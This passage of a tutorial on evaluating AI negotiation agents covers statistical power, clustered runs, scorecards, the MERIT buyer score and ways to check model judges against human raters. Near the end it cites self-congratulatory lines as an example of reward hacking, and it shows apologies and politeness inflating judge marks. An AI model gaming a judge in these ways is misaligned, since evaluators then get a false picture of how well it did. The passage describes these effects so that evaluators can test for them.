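Suppose the evaluator is comparing two agents for B across many versions of the buyer and supplier case, each with different point values. B's gain varies from one negotiation to the next with a standard deviation of 20 points, and she wants to detect a true difference of 5 points between the agents' averages. She accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. For each agent, she needs

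n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 250

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Halving the difference she wants to detect would quadruple the number of negotiations needed per agent, to about 1,000. With ten negotiations per agent, she could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more.

She can run far fewer negotiations by giving both agents the same cases and comparing their results case by case. A case that is hard for one agent will usually be hard for the other, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. If the paired results have a correlation of r, she multiplies n by 1 − r. With a correlation of 0.6, she needs about 100 matched pairs, or 200 negotiations in total instead of 500.

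Rare harms need a separate calculation. If none of 100 independent negotiations leaves a party worse off than no deal, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 negotiations with no harmful deals.

Comparing several agents also makes false findings more likely. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the six pairs would be tested at about 0.8%. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions, five of the 15 differences were significant before this correction and three after it. Testing several scores for each agent causes the same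 problem, which is another reason to name the deciding score in advance.

### Runs that share a scenario

The evaluator might try to reach 250 negotiations by running 25 scenarios ten times each. But if one scenario happens to suit an agent, all ten runs of it will tend to go well, so they provide much less evidence than ten runs of different scenarios. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same scenario, she can find the size of the problem by calculating the "design effect":

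1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and her 250 negotiations give about as much information as 68 independent ones. Repeating the same 25 scenarios more times wouldn't help much, because they could never give more information than 25/0.3, or about 83, independent negotiations.

This can invalidate a study's power calculation. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), on AI programming tools, the researchers planned their sample size and then ran each task 13 times. The design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so their planned power no longer applied. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

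The simplest solution is to treat each scenario as one observation. The evaluator averages each agent's repeats of a scenario, subtracts one agent's average from the other's, and bases her statistics on the differences. The 100 matched pairs in the earlier calculation should therefore come from 100 different scenarios.

Another method is to estimate the margin of error by redrawing whole scenarios at random, as *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) does. That study ran 214 negotiations in English and 216 in Korean but used only 12 scenarios. It reports these totals along with the number of negotiations that ended in a deal, which was 112 in English and 167 in Korean.

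Negotiations against the same counterpart aren't independent either, so the evaluator should use several counterparts as well as many scenarios.

### One scorecard for three deals

The table scores three deals from the running example. The durability threshold, calculated earlier, is the weight a side must put on the next deal for cheating not to benefit that side. The table gives the higher of the two sides' thresholds. A lower threshold is better.

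| Deal | B's gain | S's gain | Efficiency | Smaller gain | Durability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, short, 20 | 5 | 10 | 18% | 5 | 0.80 |
| fast, long, 0 | 55 | 30 | 100% | 30 | 0.25 |
| fast, long, 12.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 100% | 42.5 | 0.23 |

The wasteful compromise has a high threshold because B gains only 5 points by paying but 25 by refusing. It is also the worst deal in every other column, so the evaluator can reject it without deciding how much each column matters. The other two deals are equally efficient and almost equally durable. To choose between them, she has to decide whether 12.5 more points for B are worth 12.5 fewer for S.

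An agent's scorecard would give averages over many negotiations, and the evaluator should find the smaller of the two sides' gains in each deal before averaging. Suppose an agent agrees on fast delivery and a long contract every time, at a price of 0 in half its deals and 25 in the rest. Each side gains 42.5 points on average, which looks equal, but in every deal one side gains 55 and the other only 30. For durability, the share of deals with a threshold below, say, 0.5 would be more useful than the average threshold.

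The published table should also include the agreement rate and how often each side signed a deal that left it worse off than no deal. Miller suggests putting the standard error in parentheses below each average and stating the number of questions and groups of questions. In a negotiation test, these would be the numbers of negotiations and scenarios.

### When to use a single total

Suppose the evaluator wants one score for B's agent and takes a weighted average of B's gain and the smaller gain.

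| Weights | slow, short, 20 | fast, long, 0 | fast, long, 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% B's gain, 30% smaller gain | 5 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| 30% B's gain, 70% smaller gain | 5 | 37.5 | 42.5 |

Of the same deals, the one with a price of 0 scores highest with the first set of weights and the one with a price of 12.5 scores highest with the second. A deal can also get a high total while harming one party. Fast delivery, a short contract and a price of 5 leave S 15 points worse off than no deal, yet this deal scores 37.5 with the first set of weights, far more than the harmless compromise.

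SocialGym shows how much a total score depends on what goes into it. Games like Werewolf, in which players look for secret opponents, made up 43% of the games behind its overall ranking of ten models, and those games alone gave nearly the same ranking. The ranking from the two economic games, which involve bargaining and trading, was almost unrelated to the overall one (correlation 0.04). The low correlation may be partly noise, because the economic games clearly separated only the best model from the rest. Even so, a company that used the overall ranking to choose a negotiating agent would mostly be selecting for skill at games like Werewolf.

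Sometimes the evaluator still needs a total. Reinforcement learning requires a single reward for each negotiation, and a company that can deploy only one of ten agents has to rank them. She should then reject harmful deals before adding up the scores, fix the weights before she sees the results, and publish the columns beside the total. She should also report the weights at which the ranking changes, so that readers can apply their own. In this example, the price of 0 ranks first whenever B's gain has more than half the weight.

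As suggested earlier, scoring B's gain with a floor for S avoids weights, but someone still has to choose the floor. A principal can also understand "S must gain at least 40 points" more easily than a 30% weight on the smaller gain.

### Fitting the weights to people's choices

Researchers can also derive the weights from people's preferences. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this for agents that represent buyers. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine market settings, including monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. Their score, MERIT, combines three measures:

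- Consumer surplus (CS) is the most the buyer would pay minus the price, as a share of the most the buyer would pay minus the seller's cost.
- Negotiation power (NP) is how far the price fell from the seller's opening price, as a share of the distance from that opening price to the seller's cost.
- The acquisition ratio (AR) is how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted, according to a model that compares text.

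MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

To find the weights, the researchers had 180 crowd workers each read 20 pairs of negotiations and choose the negotiation in each pair that was better for the buyer. They then fitted the weights that best predicted these choices. MERIT's predictions scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 for profit alone. Some improvement was likely, because in half the pairs the buyers ended up with different products, and profit doesn't reflect which product the buyer wanted. The researchers don't describe testing the weights on choices left out of the fitting, but with only three weights this is probably a minor problem.

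The crowd workers judged only the buyer's side, which is a bigger limitation for two-sided scoring. In one test case, the buyer will pay up to $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400, and the seller opens at $550.

| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $100 | $0 | 3.00 |
| $450 | $50 | $50 | 2.20 |
| $500 | $0 | $100 | 1.40 |

The joint gain is $100 at every price, but MERIT is highest when the seller gains nothing. It can also misstate how well the buyer did. If the seller had opened at $650 and still agreed to $450, the buyer's score would have risen from 2.20 to 2.32 for the same camera at the same price. AgoraBench's prompts tell buyers not to overpay, but it scores a failed negotiation as 0, so by the formula a buyer who paid $510, which is $10 too much, would score more than 1.2 points higher than one who walked away.

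Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the seller's objectives. An evaluator could use MERIT to report how well an agent served a buyer, but would need a separate measure for the seller and a separate check for harm.

The researchers also put the formula in the agents' prompts, which raised GPT-4o's average score from 1.127 to 1.662 when a single product was for sale. This shows that an agent can use the formula, but not that people would prefer the result, because the same formula produced the score. The researchers also asked another language model, Gemma-3-27B, which negotiations were better for the buyer. It typically chose the agents with the formula over the standard ones in 70% to 83% of comparisons, though the strength of this evidence depends on how reliable Gemma is as a judge.

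### Comparing a model judge with people

The evaluator can calculate gains from the final terms without a judge. But she may want a language model to read thousands of transcripts and rate how honest the agents were or how much pressure they applied. She should first have people rate a sample of the same transcripts without seeing the model's ratings.

Human raters may not agree with one another. In *Everyone is unique* (2026), five people and a model judge rated 200 debt-collection negotiations. About 73% of the model's marks were within one standard deviation of the human marks. Agreement among the people was only 0.566 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An evaluator should report both figures, since a judge can hardly be expected to match people who disagree.

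Models may be more reliable at comparing conversations than at giving absolute marks. In *ProMediate* (2025), which studies negotiations with several parties, people agreed with an automated measure 91% of the time about which of two excerpts was closer to consensus, but they rated mediators about half a point higher than the model did. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which studies conversations about programming, a model judge's marks for coherence agreed only moderately with people's, but it ranked 84.3% of the pairs of clearly different systems as people did. An evaluator who wants to rank agents should test the judge's rankings directly.

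The evaluator should also choose her sample of transcripts at random from her own negotiations and keep the ambiguous ones, because a judge's accuracy can depend on which transcripts it is tested on. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a judge correctly labelled the politeness style of 91% of 43 messages on which both researchers had already agreed. On a different set its accuracy was 70%, and it recognised only one of 14 indirect criticisms. For subtle tactics, the evaluator should use experienced negotiators as raters. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) found that crowd workers agreed with experts much less than language models did.

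A judge's marks can also seem to reflect the conversation when they reflect only the result. In SocialGym, the player with the higher score also got the higher mark from a judge in 92.5% of pairs, but the transcripts included the outcomes. When He and colleagues left out the judge's mark for achieving goals, the figure fell to 81.0%. Removing the final terms from the transcript before judging conduct reduces this problem.

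### Hiding the sides and testing for politeness

Next, the evaluator should hide from the judge which side is which. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about countries in conflict, is a useful example. It masked the countries' names, repeated the judging with a model from a different family, and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' marks. It also chose a judge from a company whose models it wasn't testing.

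For B and S, she can replace company and model names with "Party 1" and "Party 2", then swap the labels in a second copy. The judge can still work out who is buying, but its marks shouldn't depend on the labels. If it compares two conversations, she should also reverse their order. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of multi-turn spoken conversations, one judge favoured whichever answer came first, and the judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did.

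Evaluators need to test separately whether politeness sways the judge model. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 model judges two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. In more realistic comparisons between different models' answers, adding apologies raised a model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, and one judge marked apologies down. Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more resistant, so an evaluator should run this test even if her judge agrees well with human raters.

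Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that leading judges generally gave lower marks to answers with biasing features than to clean versions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that most judges, including strong ones, remained easy to influence. None of these three studies tested negotiations, and newer judges may behave differently.

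A judge that rewards politeness could give B's agent a higher mark than S's even if both behaved equally well, because buyers may soften their remarks more often than sellers. In the English negotiations of *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects*, a model judge classified about 45% of buyers' demands, refusals and other potentially offensive remarks as softened, compared with 4% of sellers'.

To test this, the evaluator can take 100 transcripts, rewrite S's messages to be more courteous without changing any offer or fact, and have the judge mark both versions. People should check that the rewriting changed only the tone. If the courteous versions get higher marks for honesty, the judge is rewarding courtesy. Higher marks for the relationship could be correct, because people may well prefer to deal with a polite supplier again.

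She should also add a sentence in which the agents congratulate themselves. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) lists lines such as "We did an excellent job, we both completed our goals" as examples of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task better.

If the judge fails, asking it narrower questions may help. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 model judges. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a particular quality, such as clarity or detail. The judges weighted these qualities differently. Gemma-3-27B, the judge that Oh and colleagues used, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Keeping the judges' answers about individual qualities but fitting new weights to reference judgments raised average agreement with those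 judgments from 66.5% to 72.0%.

An evaluator could likewise ask whether S's agent made a false statement or ignored a question, instead of asking which side behaved better. She could then fit the weights to her human ratings and repeat the politeness test on transcripts she didn't use for the fitting. If courtesy still raises the honesty score, she should have people rate honesty or leave it out of the ranking.
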